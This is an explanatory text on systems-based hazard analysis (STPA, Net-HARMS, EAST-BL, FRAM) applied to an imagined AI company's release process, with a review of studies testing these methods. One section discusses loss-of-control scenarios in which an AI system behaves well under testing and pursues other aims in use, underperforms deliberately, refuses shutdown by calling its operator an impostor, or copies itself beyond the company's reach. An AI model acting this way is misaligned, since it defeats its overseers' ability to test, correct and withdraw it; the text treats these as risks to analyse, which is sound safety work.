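The chief executive is at the top of the company's diagram and has authority over the release committee and the head of research. The committee tells the deployment team to launch, hold or withdraw a version. The deployment team carries out these decisions on the servers that customers use, and sends the committee error logs and complaints. The head of research directs the training team, which keeps improving the model but has no arrow connecting it to the committee. The evaluation team tests copies of the model and reports the results to the committee.

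To check whether the feedback is sufficient, the analysts work backwards from responsibilities. The committee is responsible for approving only versions within the limits, so its process model has to include which version the deployment team is about to launch and how that version performs. The evaluation reports cover performance, but the diagram shows no feedback to the committee about which version is about to launch. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure is sometimes enough to expose a flaw like this. If the analysts overlook it, they may still find it in the later steps.

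An arrow means only that a channel exists. The analysts don't assume that the deployment team will follow an instruction or that a report will arrive on time. They leave out detail at first, for instance by treating the committee's members as a single controller, and add it later where it matters.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways:

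1. The controller doesn't give the control action when the situation requires it.
2. The controller gives it in a situation where it creates a hazard.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

The last applies only to actions that continue over time. A hold continues until the committee lifts it, but approval and withdrawal are single decisions. The table lists the company's unsafe control actions, with the hazard each could lead to in brackets.

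| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The current version is about to be switched off and customers have no substitute (lost service) | The new version exceeds the limits (harmful version) | Approval comes before the filter that keeps the new version within the limits is running (harmful version) | Not applicable |
| Hold | An approved version exceeds the limits (harmful version) | The version on hold would replace a harmful one in service (harmful version) | The hold reaches the deployment team after the launch (harmful version) | The committee lifts the hold before the training team has fixed the fault (harmful version) |
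| Withdraw | The version in service exceeds the limits (harmful version) | Customers depend on the version and have no substitute (lost service) | Withdrawal comes days after the version in service begins to exceed the limits (harmful version) | Not applicable |

Each entry gives a context, because no control action here is unsafe in every situation. The context has to be the actual state of affairs, such as "the new version exceeds the limits". "The committee wrongly believes that the new version is within the limits" doesn't belong in the table, because a false belief is a cause, and the final step covers causes.

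The table also shows a conflict. If the version in service exceeds the limits and customers have no substitute, withdrawing the model and leaving it running are both unsafe. The committee cannot resolve this at the meeting, so the company has to prepare for it earlier, for example by keeping the previous version ready to take over.

Analysts keep an entry even if a safeguard already exists. For example, the company's customers confirm each deletion before the model carries it out, which might catch some of a harmful version's mistakes. But Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, and in the worst case customers confirm deletions without reading the request. As with hazards, analysts turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller, such as "the committee must not approve a version that exceeds the limits".

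### A loss scenario in which nobody fails

A constraint like that is of little use until the company knows why the committee might break it. In the final step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. The controller might break down, follow a bad decision rule, receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, or have a wrong process model. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to stop at "wrong process model", because they can't prevent the error without knowing its cause.

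Suppose the company's limit for wrongly deleted files is 1 in 50,000 tasks. On 1 June, the evaluation team starts three weeks of tests on a copy of version 7. It finds a rate of 1 in 60,000 and correctly reports that the model is within the limit. Meanwhile, the training team keeps working, as the head of research has asked, and on 15 June it finishes version 8, which is faster but deletes the wrong files in 1 in 20,000 tasks. The committee meets on 24 June, reads the report, applies its rule and approves the model. The deployment team's standing instructions are to launch the latest version, so it launches version 8.

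Customers run 2 million tasks a week. Version 7 would have wrongly deleted files in about 33 of them, which is within the company's limit of 40. Version 8 does so in 100. Everyone did what their job required, but the company tested version 7 and released version 8.

The committee believed that the tested model was the one awaiting launch because the report gave no version number and nobody told the committee about updates. Perhaps it should have asked which version the report covered, but its procedure didn't require it to, and blaming its members wouldn't prevent their successors from making the same mistake.

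The analysts can derive safety requirements from this explanation. Every evaluation report must identify the exact version tested, for instance by a digital fingerprint of the model's files. Approval must apply only to that version, and the deployment system must block the launch of any other. This automatic check is a new controller, so the analysts add it to the diagram and examine its control actions too. They might find that it could block an urgent repair to a harmful version because the repaired model has a new fingerprint.

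An analyst filling in an FMEA worksheet could easily miss the original scenario, because the report was accurate and no team failed at its task. A HAZOP group applying the guide word "late" to the report might well notice that it can go out of date. Analysts could therefore find the scenario with other methods, but STPA directs them to it by having them ask what the committee needs to know and how it would find out.

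Similarly, a Titan rocket and the Milstar satellite it was carrying were lost because of a typing error in the data that the rocket's computer used for steering. *Engineering a Safer World* recounts that nobody was testing the software with the actual data because each group of developers thought another group was doing it.

Analysts also need scenarios in which the controller makes the right decision but the system doesn't carry it out properly. The committee might order a withdrawal while a cloud provider keeps serving its own copy of the model. A delayed command can be as dangerous as a lost one. Leveson and Thomas describe a military aircraft on which a maintenance worker had engaged a lock to stop the bomb bay door from closing on him. People in the cockpit gave the command to close the door, but nothing happened. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the aircraft executed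 the old command and the door killed him. The AI company could make a similar mistake if its deployment team acted on an approval that was several weeks old.

### STPA within the ISO 31000 cycle

Most of this work falls under risk identification in ISO 31000. Choosing the losses and system boundary overlaps with the step on scope, context and criteria, and the safety requirements are possible risk treatments. After release, the company can also monitor whether the assumptions behind the analysis still hold, such as the assumption that customers read what they confirm.

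Companies that choose STPA can now consult a separate standard for it, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which applies to organisational processes and regulators as well as to products. Vernacchia, who chairs SAE's STPA task force, reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) that practitioners from more than 47 companies developed the standard over five years. The standard specifies the steps and what analysts must produce at each one, while a companion document explains how to do the work. Vernacchia adds that practitioners should keep up with changes to the method, such as a new approach to loss scenarios that Thomas introduced in 2024.

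The four steps don't produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas leave them out deliberately, arguing that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before the detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. They also say that teams on real projects have often dismissed reasonable scenarios as extremely unlikely. The SAE standard covers risk estimation in an appendix.

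That is a good reason to keep likelihood out of the search for hazards, but it doesn't help a company decide what to do next. In ISO's cycle, the company still has to analyse each risk and compare it with its criteria. It can sometimes estimate the likelihood from its own records. For example, after using STPA to identify that the wrong version of a model could go out, the company might count how often the model changed between testing and launch. If that happened in 6 of its last 20 releases, the company has a fair idea of how often the wrong version could go out.

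STPA also does little to rank its results. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they can lead to, which works when some threaten lives and others only a delay. In the release example, all ten unsafe control actions can lead to both losses, so they all rank equally. A company that can afford to fix only three of them would need another way to choose.

A list of unsafe control actions can be incomplete even if it covers all four types. Leveson and Thomas call the types "provably complete", which is plausible, since a controller either gives a control action or doesn't, and if it does, the remaining questions concern its content, timing and duration. But analysts can still overlook contexts in which an action is unsafe, and they won't examine a control action missing from their diagram. For example, the release committee has no power to restrict a model to low-risk customers,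 so the table has no row for failing to do so.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in many evaluations it found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found, along with many others, and took much less time and far fewer resources. Koessler and Schuett, however, thought it required a lot of time and skill. Leveson also argues that because STAMP includes chains of failures as a special case, analysts who use STPA can find anything that the older methods find. This shows what a good analyst could find, but controlled tests are needed to establish what analysts find in practice.

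### Does anyone control the system?

Before drawing a control structure, analysts should ask whether the system has one. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about nuclear safety management, argue that successful control requires a model of the system, the ability to observe it, the ability to steer it, and a preference function (a way to tell better outcomes from worse). These conditions are close to Leveson's four and make a useful test.

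In the case of the forty companies that each release a model which makes online information slightly less reliable, nobody has the authority to limit the combined effect, and each company observes only its own share. STPA can accommodate many controllers. Leveson's diagrams of regulated industries span several levels, as Rasmussen's model does, and she says that government regulation isn't essential as long as responsibility for safety is suitably distributed, which it isn't here. An analyst could add an imaginary regulator to the diagram and work out what it would need to know and do. This might be a good way to design an institution, but it wouldn't be an analysis of the system as it exists.

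Leveson's statements leave some doubt about how far the method extends. According to the handbook, systems theory, on which STAMP rests, is best suited to systems that people have designed, while complexity theory better suits communities and other social systems that nobody designed. Yet *Engineering a Safer World* names the financial system, which went into crisis in 2007, as a social system that could benefit from systems engineering. The two views are compatible if lawmakers can redesign the rules of finance. It is harder to see who would redesign the rules for everything that people read online. For large populations and undesigned systems, *An STPA Primer* points to epidemiology, in which researchers collect data on harm and look for patterns. Researchers can do this without a control diagram, but only after the harm has begun.

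Systems that change their own structure pose another problem. Leveson accepts that control structures "always change over time", particularly when they include people, and her remedy is to keep checking that the controls still work. This is enough if reviews happen more often than important changes. According to the handbook, systems theory suits cases where people know the basic design and control any changes to it. An AI agent that can write its own tools or start other agents may add controllers and connections in an afternoon, so the diagram would be out of date by the next quarterly review.

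Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to apply this approach to loss of control over AI, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They analyse a single loop in which human controllers oversee a process that contains an AI system, and they list ways the loop could fail. They leave several harder cases to future work, including systems with no single controller, systems with multiple AI agents, and AI systems that modify their own training process or architecture. They say it is an open question whether the approach works for AGI.

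### A process more capable than its controller

A controller doesn't have to be more capable than what it controls. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have applied STPA to organisations, where one chief executive directs thousands of people who collectively know and can do far more. The chief executive does this through layers of managers, which the analysts can draw.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. An AI system may be much faster than its human controllers, and it may be able to deceive them on a larger scale than any employee could. Speed alone can make the release committee too slow to respond. At 2 million tasks a week, customers run about 286,000 tasks during the day it takes to call a meeting. If the committee can't react in time, it has to predict what the model will do, and Barrett and colleagues warn that people may be poor at predicting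 a fast and complex AI system.

Deception would undermine the feedback that the whole loop depends on. In one scenario, an AI system recognises when people are testing it, behaves well, and pursues other aims once it is in use. The release committee could then do everything right, including checking the fingerprint, and still approve a model whose test results were misleading. In another scenario, the system refuses a command by claiming that the person who gave it is an impostor. The people in charge might also see that they should switch the model off but be unwilling to, because a company's revenue or a hospital's daily work depends on it.

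These scenarios fit fairly easily into STPA's categories, as a wrong process model, a control action that the process doesn't execute, and a control action that the controller doesn't give. Classifying them this way doesn't mean anyone knows how to prevent them. An analyst can quickly write "the evaluation team must detect deliberate underperformance" as a requirement, though there may be no way to meet it.

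A more basic objection is that STPA models the world as control structures, so it may have nothing to offer for an AI system so advanced that people can't build an effective control structure for it. Barrett and colleagues reply that the modelling can still help designers realise that a system they are considering is uncontrollable and shouldn't be built. In ISO's terms, the company would then avoid the risk instead of reducing it.

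Suppose the analysts require that the committee can always withdraw the model, and then find that the model could copy itself to servers outside the company's reach. If no available design rules this out, the analysis would be useful because it would show that the company can't enforce the constraint before anyone spends money on training. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting at the concept stage for a similar reason, citing a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions at that stage.

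The reply is sound, but it depends on analysts recognising an uncontrollable system. STPA has no test for whether an unmet requirement can ever be met, and a company that wants to go ahead will usually assume that it can. The diagram can also suggest control that doesn't exist, because an arrow labelled "shut down" from a committee to an AI system looks the same whether or not the system would shut down. Barrett and colleagues also say that their framework is meant to structure thinking about control on the assumption that more capable systems exist, not to settle whether developers should train or deploy them. To use STPA as an argument against building such a system, a company would have to drop that assumption and decide beforehand which unmet requirements would make it stop.

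## How network methods trace combined risks

An STPA diagram shows who controls what. Other systems-based methods use a network showing how one piece of work affects another, so analysts can apply them even where nobody has authority over everyone involved. Dallat, Salmon and Goode introduced one of them, Net-HARMS, in 2018 to trace combined risks across a whole work system. Analysts use EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork with Broken Links) to examine what happens when information doesn't reach someone who needs it. They use FRAM to study how ordinary variation in work can build up.

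A small case shows how these methods differ. The imaginary company's evaluation team tests a new version of the model and writes a report. The deployment team uses the report to decide how strictly to filter requests for help with fraud, then launches the version. An outside auditor uses the same report to choose which requests to check after the launch, and tells the deployment team what it finds. The case has three tasks (testing, deployment and audit) and three links (testing to deployment, testing to audit, and audit back to deployment).

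### Net-HARMS and the risks that create other risks

Analysts first state the overall goal, then divide it into tasks and subdivide those until they have enough detail. Testing could be divided into choosing the test requests, running them and writing the report, but the case has only three tasks, to keep it small.

They then draw the tasks as a network, which takes some judgement about what counts as a link. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, an EAST-BL study of an imagined AGI system, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) linked two tasks if people would do them together or in sequence, if the outcome of one would influence the other, or if one depended on the other's completion. The same rules would work for Net-HARMS.

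Next, the analysts apply a list of risk modes, which are general ways a task can go wrong. Hutchinson writes in *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, a summary of the original paper, that Dallat and colleagues adapted an older method for predicting human error so that it covers everyone who influences the work. Five of the ten modes concern the task itself, four concern communication and one concerns the environment. The table applies them to testing.

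| Risk mode | Example for the evaluation team |
|---|---|
| Task mistimed | The team finishes testing after the launch |
| Task omitted | The team skips the tests because the update looks minor |
| Task completed inadequately | The team tests requests in English only |
| Inadequate task object | The set of test requests is out of date |
| Inappropriate task | The team measures speed when it should measure fraud |
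| Information not communicated | Nobody sends the report |
| Wrong information communicated | The report gives another version's results |
| Inadequate information communicated | The report doesn't say which languages the team tested |
| Communication mistimed | The report arrives after the deployment team has set the filter |
| Adverse environmental conditions | A network outage interrupts the tests |

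The analysts record the risks they find credible and a control for each. They can also rate each risk's probability and severity as low, medium or high, although this reintroduces some of the weaknesses of a risk matrix.

Analysts then go through the network again, asking how each listed risk would affect every linked task and applying the risk modes to those tasks too. Suppose the evaluation team tests only in English. The deployment team sees a low fraud rate in the report and sets a loose filter, which lets through fraudulent requests in Portuguese. The auditor samples only the kinds of request in the report, so it also checks only English. The loose filter and the narrow audit are emergent risks in the Net-HARMS sense, even though the deployment team and the auditor acted reasonably on the report they had.

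Dallat and colleagues want controls for the emergent risks as well as the original ones. Testing in Portuguese would address this gap. If the auditor also chose its own sample, it might catch other gaps in the report, including ones nobody had anticipated.

The link from audit to deployment gives another emergent risk, in which the deployment team loosens the filter further after a clean audit. All three results would appear on the analysts' list, but as separate entries. Someone might rate the loose filter as low risk because the auditor should notice the problem, and someone else might rate the narrow audit as low risk because the filter should block the requests. Both would be wrong because each relies on the other safeguard, which is also weak. The analysts could easily fail to connect the entries because they follow one link at a time.

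Dallat and colleagues demonstrated the method on a five-day outdoor education programme. Hutchinson reports that they found 1,363 emergent risks, 5.8 times the number of task risks. Of the emergent risks, 1,131 came from designing, planning and reviewing the programme and 232 from running it. Dallat and colleagues conclude that the work before and after the activity has the most potential to introduce risk.

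The planning, design and review tasks produced about eight emergent risks for every task risk, compared with two or three for the delivery tasks. This agrees with Rasmussen's view of accidents, but the count also reflects how the analysts drew the network. A planning task that feeds into six others gives them six places to look for emergent risks, compared with one for a task with a single link, so some of the difference may come from the number of links. The count also doesn't show which risks were serious.

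### EAST-BL and missing information

EAST-BL rests on the premise that most accidents, if not all, happen at least partly because information failed to pass between agents or tasks. Stanton and Harvey state this premise in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* and use it to explain the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where the bridge crew didn't learn the state of the bow doors. Rasmussen explained the same accident by the decisions of departments trying to save money or time. Both explanations can be true, but an analyst who started from Rasmussen's would examine the company's decisions rather than the ship's communications.

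Analysts using EAST-BL draw three networks:

- **Task network:** the tasks and the relationships between them.
- **Social network:** the agents, which can be people, organisations or machines, and what they communicate to one another.
- **Information network:** the pieces of information in use and how they relate.

Analysts combine the networks by marking which agents use each piece of information, and in which tasks. This shows what should pass along every link. They then break each link in the task and social networks in turn, ask what would happen if each piece of information didn't get through, and suggest a remedy. They don't break links in the information network, because Stanton and Harvey attribute every failure of information to an agent or a task.

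Stanton and Harvey tried this on a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles, so that ships' crews can practise detecting missiles. One link connects the pilots to the duty holder, the person accountable for assessing the risk to life. The duty holder should pass eight kinds of information to the pilots, such as the limits on flying and the likelihood of known risks, and the pilots should pass eight kinds back. If reports of near misses don't reach the duty holder, he or she can't act on them. The expert who advised on the study said that pilots varied in what they reported because they disagreed about what counted as a near miss. By breaking 19 social links and 12 task links, Stanton and Harvey identified 137 risks.

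In the company's case, suppose the report contains two pieces of information, the fraud rate and the languages tested. Breaking the social links gives five results:

| From | To | Missing information | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | Deployment team | Fraud rate | The team has to guess how strict the filter should be |
| Evaluation team | Deployment team | Languages tested | The team assumes the fraud rate applies to every language |
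| Evaluation team | Auditor | Fraud rate | The auditor can't tell whether the model is doing worse than expected |
| Evaluation team | Auditor | Languages tested | The auditor doesn't know that it should check other languages |
| Auditor | Deployment team | Audit findings | The team leaves a faulty filter in place |

Breaking the task links would give much the same results here, because each team has one task. In a larger system, where one team does several tasks or several teams share a task, the two networks would differ more.

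EAST-BL makes the analyst consider the languages separately from the rest of the report. The Net-HARMS mode "inadequate information communicated" covers the same problem, but the analyst has to think of what might be missing. EAST-BL only helps if somebody has already put the languages in the information network. It also gives less help with a failure in the testing itself, because no link breaks if the team clearly reports that it tested only English and everyone receives the report.

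Harm that people cause with full information is harder still to trace. Suppose the evaluation team does test in Portuguese, finds that the model helps with 1 in 50 fraudulent requests, and tells everyone. The deployment team has a sales target for Brazil and launches with the loose filter anyway. The auditor wants the company to renew its contract and calls the rate acceptable. An analyst who only breaks links won't find this scenario, because all the information got through. In Net-HARMS, the mode "inappropriate task" at least prompts the analyst to consider a launch that shouldn't go ahead, but not to ask about sales targets or audit contracts.

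Stanton and Harvey's most interesting result stretches their own premise. The Navy had raised the Hawk's minimum height to protect the pilots, but at the new height the jet no longer resembled a sea-skimming missile. This made the crews' training less realistic and put them in more danger in a real attack. Stanton and Harvey record this as altitude failing to pass from the flying task to the training task. But the crews could know the jet's exact height and still get poor practice, so the problem is a conflict between two tasks rather than a missing message. The background account already mentions the worse training, so the network analysis may have organised a concern people already had.

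An analyst can look for such conflicts while breaking the links, as Stanton and Harvey evidently did, or add another method. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues studied an imagined AGI-based combat aircraft by combining EAST-BL with an analysis of broken nodes.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

Net-HARMS and EAST-BL prompt analysts to imagine something going wrong. In FRAM, which the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, analysts start from how people normally do the work. People constantly adjust to the time and resources they have. These adjustments are usually why the work succeeds, but they sometimes cause it to fail.

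Analysts describe each activity as a function with six aspects. For the launch of a new version, these could be:

- **Input:** the evaluation report, which the deployment team acts on.
- **Output:** the version in use, with its filter.
- **Precondition:** clearance from the security team.
- **Resource:** the engineers' working hours.
- **Control:** the company's launch policy.
- **Time:** the launch date, which is a Monday.

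Two functions are coupled when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. The analysts consider how each output might vary, for example in timing or precision, and whether the next function would absorb the variation or add to it.

Suppose the evaluation team usually reports on Wednesday, but in a busy week it runs fewer tests and reports on Friday. The launch date stays the same, so the deployment team spends one day on the filter instead of three. It isn't worried, because the auditor will check the version later. The auditor has found nothing for months and now looks at 20 requests instead of 50. It reports no problems, and the evaluation team concludes that the shorter tests are good enough. The company would consider each change normal, but each encourages the next. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with small vibrations that reinforce one another and build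 into a large one.

A FRAM analyst has a good chance of noticing this loop because the method doesn't require a failed task or a lost message. But the analyst has to decide how much variation is too much and which of the many couplings to follow.

### How quickly the combinations grow

The number of questions in Net-HARMS depends mainly on the links. With n tasks, m risk modes and L links, counting each direction separately, the maximum is:

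Task risks: n × m

Emergent risks: L × m × m

The company's case has three tasks, ten modes and three links, which gives up to 30 questions about single tasks and 300 about linked tasks. With 20 tasks that each affect four others, there are 80 links, which gives up to 200 questions about single tasks and 8,000 about linked tasks. If every task affects every other, there are 380 links and up to 38,000 questions about linked tasks.

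Analysts can probably dismiss most of these combinations quickly, since the outdoor study found about six emergent risks for each task risk. Following a risk through one more task takes much more work. In the network with 80 links, each of the 8,000 combinations leads to four more tasks with ten modes each, for a total of 320,000 combinations. Stopping after one link is therefore sensible, but it leaves analysts to piece together longer chains themselves.

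EAST-BL produces a shorter list because analysts break the links one at a time. Stanton and Harvey leave simultaneous failures to future research. Their 137 risks would form 9,316 pairs and 419,220 groups of three. Reviewing the pairs alone, at one minute each, would take about 155 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

Examining breaks one at a time can make a system look safer than it is. If the auditor knows which languages the evaluation team tested but the deployment team doesn't, the auditor can check Portuguese and report the problem. If only the auditor lacks this information, the deployment team can set a stricter filter. The fraudulent requests get through when neither knows, which could easily happen because both read the same report.

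### Hazards outside the network

Analysts can save work by drawing fewer, larger tasks. McLean and colleagues kept their tasks general so that the networks wouldn't become "too unwieldy". They also considered only communication between the imagined AGI system and other agents, which left out communication between the government and drivers, for example. These choices are reasonable for a study with 33 agents, but they determine what the analysts can find. In the company's case, testing and writing the report are one task, so nobody asks what would happen if a tester found a problem and the report's writer left it out.

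The network also depends on who supplies the information. Stanton and Harvey built theirs from official documents and two interviews with one expert. They say nobody can know whether such an analysis is exhaustive, and that it is sensible to assume it isn't.

This dependence, which STPA shares, is a serious problem for general-purpose models because much of the system takes shape after launch. The three-task network contains no customers. If a customer connects the model to its payment system, this adds tasks, agents and links that analysts can't find by studying the old network more carefully. An analyst can add the model itself as an agent, but still has to guess what information it will pass on and to whom.

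A network drawn for one of the forty companies would not show their combined effect either. An analyst could draw a single network that includes all forty and the public, but would find no broken link between them, and none of the three methods prompts anyone to add up the effects.

Using more analysts is a partial remedy. *More than People, Equipment and Environment* reports that having several people apply Net-HARMS was central to finding the largest number of credible risks. It would be better still for the analysts to draw their networks separately and then compare them, because analysts who work from the same diagram will all miss what it leaves out.

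## Controlled tests of accuracy and consistency

Researchers can test whether several analysts find more risks than one, and whether STPA finds more than Net-HARMS. They train people in a method, ask them to list a system's risks, and compare the results with a benchmark, usually a list that experts drew up in advance. Such tests are rare. In 1999, Neville Stanton and a colleague challenged human factors researchers to prove that their methods work as claimed. Two decades later, Salmon, Read and colleagues (2020) reported in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that researchers who use systems-based methods had done little to respond.

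### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the imaginary company divides the release of a model into 11 tasks, and an analyst applies the ten Net-HARMS risk modes to each one. This gives 110 combinations, and the analyst marks those they judge to be credible risks. Experts have already marked 50. The analyst marks 40, of which 25 match the experts' choices.

| | Experts marked the box | Experts left it blank |
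|---|---|---|
| **Analyst marked the box** | 25 hits | 15 false alarms |
| **Analyst left it blank** | 25 misses | 45 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of the risks identified by the experts that the analyst also found. The false alarm rate is the share of the boxes left blank by the experts that the analyst marked.

Hit rate = 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.50

False alarm rate = 15 / (15 + 45) = 0.25

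An analyst can get a perfect hit rate by marking all 110 boxes, so the hit rate means little without the false alarm rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four counts. With H for hits, M for misses, F for false alarms and C for correct rejections, the formula is:

MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

Here it gives (1,125 − 375) / √(40 × 50 × 60 × 70), or about 0.26. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement with the experts, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and −1 means the analyst marked exactly the boxes the experts left blank. Someone who marked 40 boxes at random would get about 18 hits, so this analyst's 25 hits show some skill, but not much.

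The number of correct rejections depends heavily on how the researchers set up the grid. Adding another 110 boxes that nobody would mark would lower the false alarm rate to 0.09 and raise the coefficient to 0.45, even though the analyst's list would stay the same. This makes it hard to compare scores between studies, or between methods that divide a system differently.

Researchers use "validity" to mean accuracy against a benchmark and "reliability" to mean consistency. To measure reliability, they compare an analyst's list with another analyst's, or with one the same analyst made earlier, instead of with the experts' list. An analyst who gives very different answers about the same system in March and April can't have been right both times. But consistent answers can still be wrong if the analyst repeats the same mistakes.

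### Tests of systems-based methods

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Adam Hulme and four colleagues tested the consistency and accuracy of STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. For all three methods, individual participants' consistency between occasions and their accuracy against a benchmark were weak to moderate. Participants using STPA identified the most risks, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

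The finding is more believable because the team included Stanton and Paul Salmon, who helped develop Net-HARMS and had little to gain from a poor result for their own methods.

The three methods may still differ in quality, because a trial can easily miss a real difference when the same person's answers vary this much from one session to the next. STPA produced the longest list, but it may not be the most accurate method, because people who list more things also tend to make more mistakes. *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* compares two techniques on a simpler task, in which participants described the causal links in four objects, including a flashlight. One technique produced a higher hit rate for all four objects, but also a higher false alarm rate for three.

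*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a related experiment on methods for explaining past accidents. Of the 43 people who attended the first workshop, 30 completed both sessions and produced usable results. They worked in safety or human factors, and received most of their training on the day. For each of three systems-based methods, they practised for half an hour on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster, then spent an hour analysing a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian. They repeated the exercise four weeks later.

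The researchers gave participants the contributing factors, such as a list of 37 for the AcciMap exercise, so participants only had to place them in the system and, in AcciMap, draw the links between them. Consistency was still weak to moderate for all three methods. STAMP-CAST, which shares STPA's accident model, produced significantly more agreement between people than the other two, although that comparison involved only ten participants. An earlier test of the same methods' accuracy also gave weak to moderate results, below the level of about 0.8 that the researchers considered acceptable.

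People probably disagree most about the parts of a system that matter for emergent hazards. The same paper summarises a study by Igene, Johnson and Long, in which three teams used AcciMap in a healthcare setting. The teams were more consistent about front-line actors and processes than about the organisation above them. They also drew different numbers of causal links (15, 31 and 21).

This variation makes it hard to interpret the study with the best result for STPA. McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared STPA, EAST-BL, Net-HARMS and FRAM on a hypothetical system of physically demanding work. STPA had the highest hit rate and Matthews coefficient, and the second-lowest false alarm rate, when measured against a benchmark analysis.

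But each method had only one analyst. The person who used STPA may have known more about manual work or simply been more thorough, and the design can't separate this from the effect of the method. In Igene, Johnson and Long's study, one team found twice as many links as another even though all three teams used the same method. Taken with Hulme and colleagues' finding that STPA produced the longest list, McCormack's result is mild evidence in STPA's favour.

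### Pooling several people's analyses

*Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode) compared two groups' analyses with an expert analysis. Individuals in both groups did poorly, but pooling the analyses improved validity significantly, and the researchers describe the pooled result as highly valid.

Individual results were also poor in another group. Salmon, King and colleagues (2023), in *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, trained 67 healthcare practitioners in Queensland and asked them to use Net-HARMS on the task of giving patients their medication. Validity was poor for both single-task and emergent risks. A hospital that relied on one trained nurse's list of risks would therefore probably miss many of them.

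Pooling analysts' judgements helps because people miss different risks, but it also combines their false alarms. Suppose five analysts each have the hit rate of 0.50 and false alarm rate of 0.25 from the example, and their judgements are independent. If the company keeps every box that anyone marked, it has about a 3 per cent chance of missing a given risk (0.5⁵) and about a 76 per cent chance of keeping a given blank box (1 − 0.75⁵). The table also gives the results of stricter rules, rounded to whole boxes.

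| Which risks the company keeps | Hits (out of 50) | False alarms (out of 60) | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those marked by a single analyst working alone | 25 | 15 | 0.26 |
| Those marked by any of the five | 48 | 46 | 0.27 |
| Those marked by at least two of the five | 41 | 22 | 0.46 |
| Those marked by at least three of the five | 25 | 6 | 0.44 |

Keeping everything nearly doubles the hits and triples the false alarms, so the coefficient hardly changes. As *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* puts it, "aggregating noise produces more of it". The improvement Dallat and colleagues found suggests that their participants raised fewer false alarms than these analysts, or that more of their participants raised the same false alarms.

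Requiring two people to agree gives the best score here, but it has the serious drawback of removing any emergent hazard that only one analyst notices, such as an auditor and a deployment team relying on the same flawed report. A company looking for unfamiliar hazards may do better to keep every suggestion and spend time checking them, because losing an hour to a false alarm is minor compared with missing a hazard that injures someone.

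The calculation also assumes that the analysts' mistakes are independent. If all five learned the method from the same trainer or worked from the same diagram, they would probably miss some of the same risks, and pooling their results can't recover a risk that everyone missed.

### Comparisons with older methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Three groups of seven each analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different technique on each system, so the results for a technique did not depend on a single group. Before each task, the students had two hours of training in the technique, then up to two hours to write software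 safety requirements.

| Technique | Mean recall | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 88 |

The differences in recall and the extra time for STPA were both statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measure efficiency by time alone and conclude that the older techniques seem more efficient. Dividing recall by time, however, gives STPA a slight advantage, with 0.23 per hour compared with 0.21 for FMEA and 0.16 for fault trees.

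Recall here differs from the hit rate. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements each technique produced by the total from all three, so a requirement that every group missed doesn't lower any technique's recall. They also didn't count false alarms. The three mean recalls sum to 1, which would happen if no two techniques produced the same requirement, or if the total included duplicates. The second seems more likely, since all three techniques should lead students to require that train doors stay shut while the train is moving. If so, the figures show which technique produced the longest list, and some of the requirements on it may have been wrong or trivial.

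Experienced people from industry took part in a University of Queensland study of automated mining. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine participants. The workshops covered driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely controlled coal processing plant. Participants tried four methods:

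- **Preliminary hazard analysis:** a group discusses what could go wrong, why, and what to do about it.
- **FMECA:** this is FMEA with a ranking of how critical each failure is.
- **STPA:** participants drew a control structure and looked for unsafe control actions.
- **SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience):** analysts ask how people might really carry out a task, for example by guessing, copying others or responding automatically, and whether the design should encourage, prevent or tolerate this.

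SAfER's prompts would suit the release example, because an analyst prompted to consider automatic responses might well think of reviewers who approve a payment in two seconds.

The mining study measured participants' opinions of the methods and had no benchmark for counting hits. On a five-point scale of overall effectiveness, SAfER averaged 3.96, STPA 3.83, preliminary hazard analysis 3.78 and FMECA 3.70. These scores are too close to support a ranking, especially because the researchers had no post-workshop surveys from the haul truck group. Participants found preliminary hazard analysis the easiest to learn and STPA the hardest.

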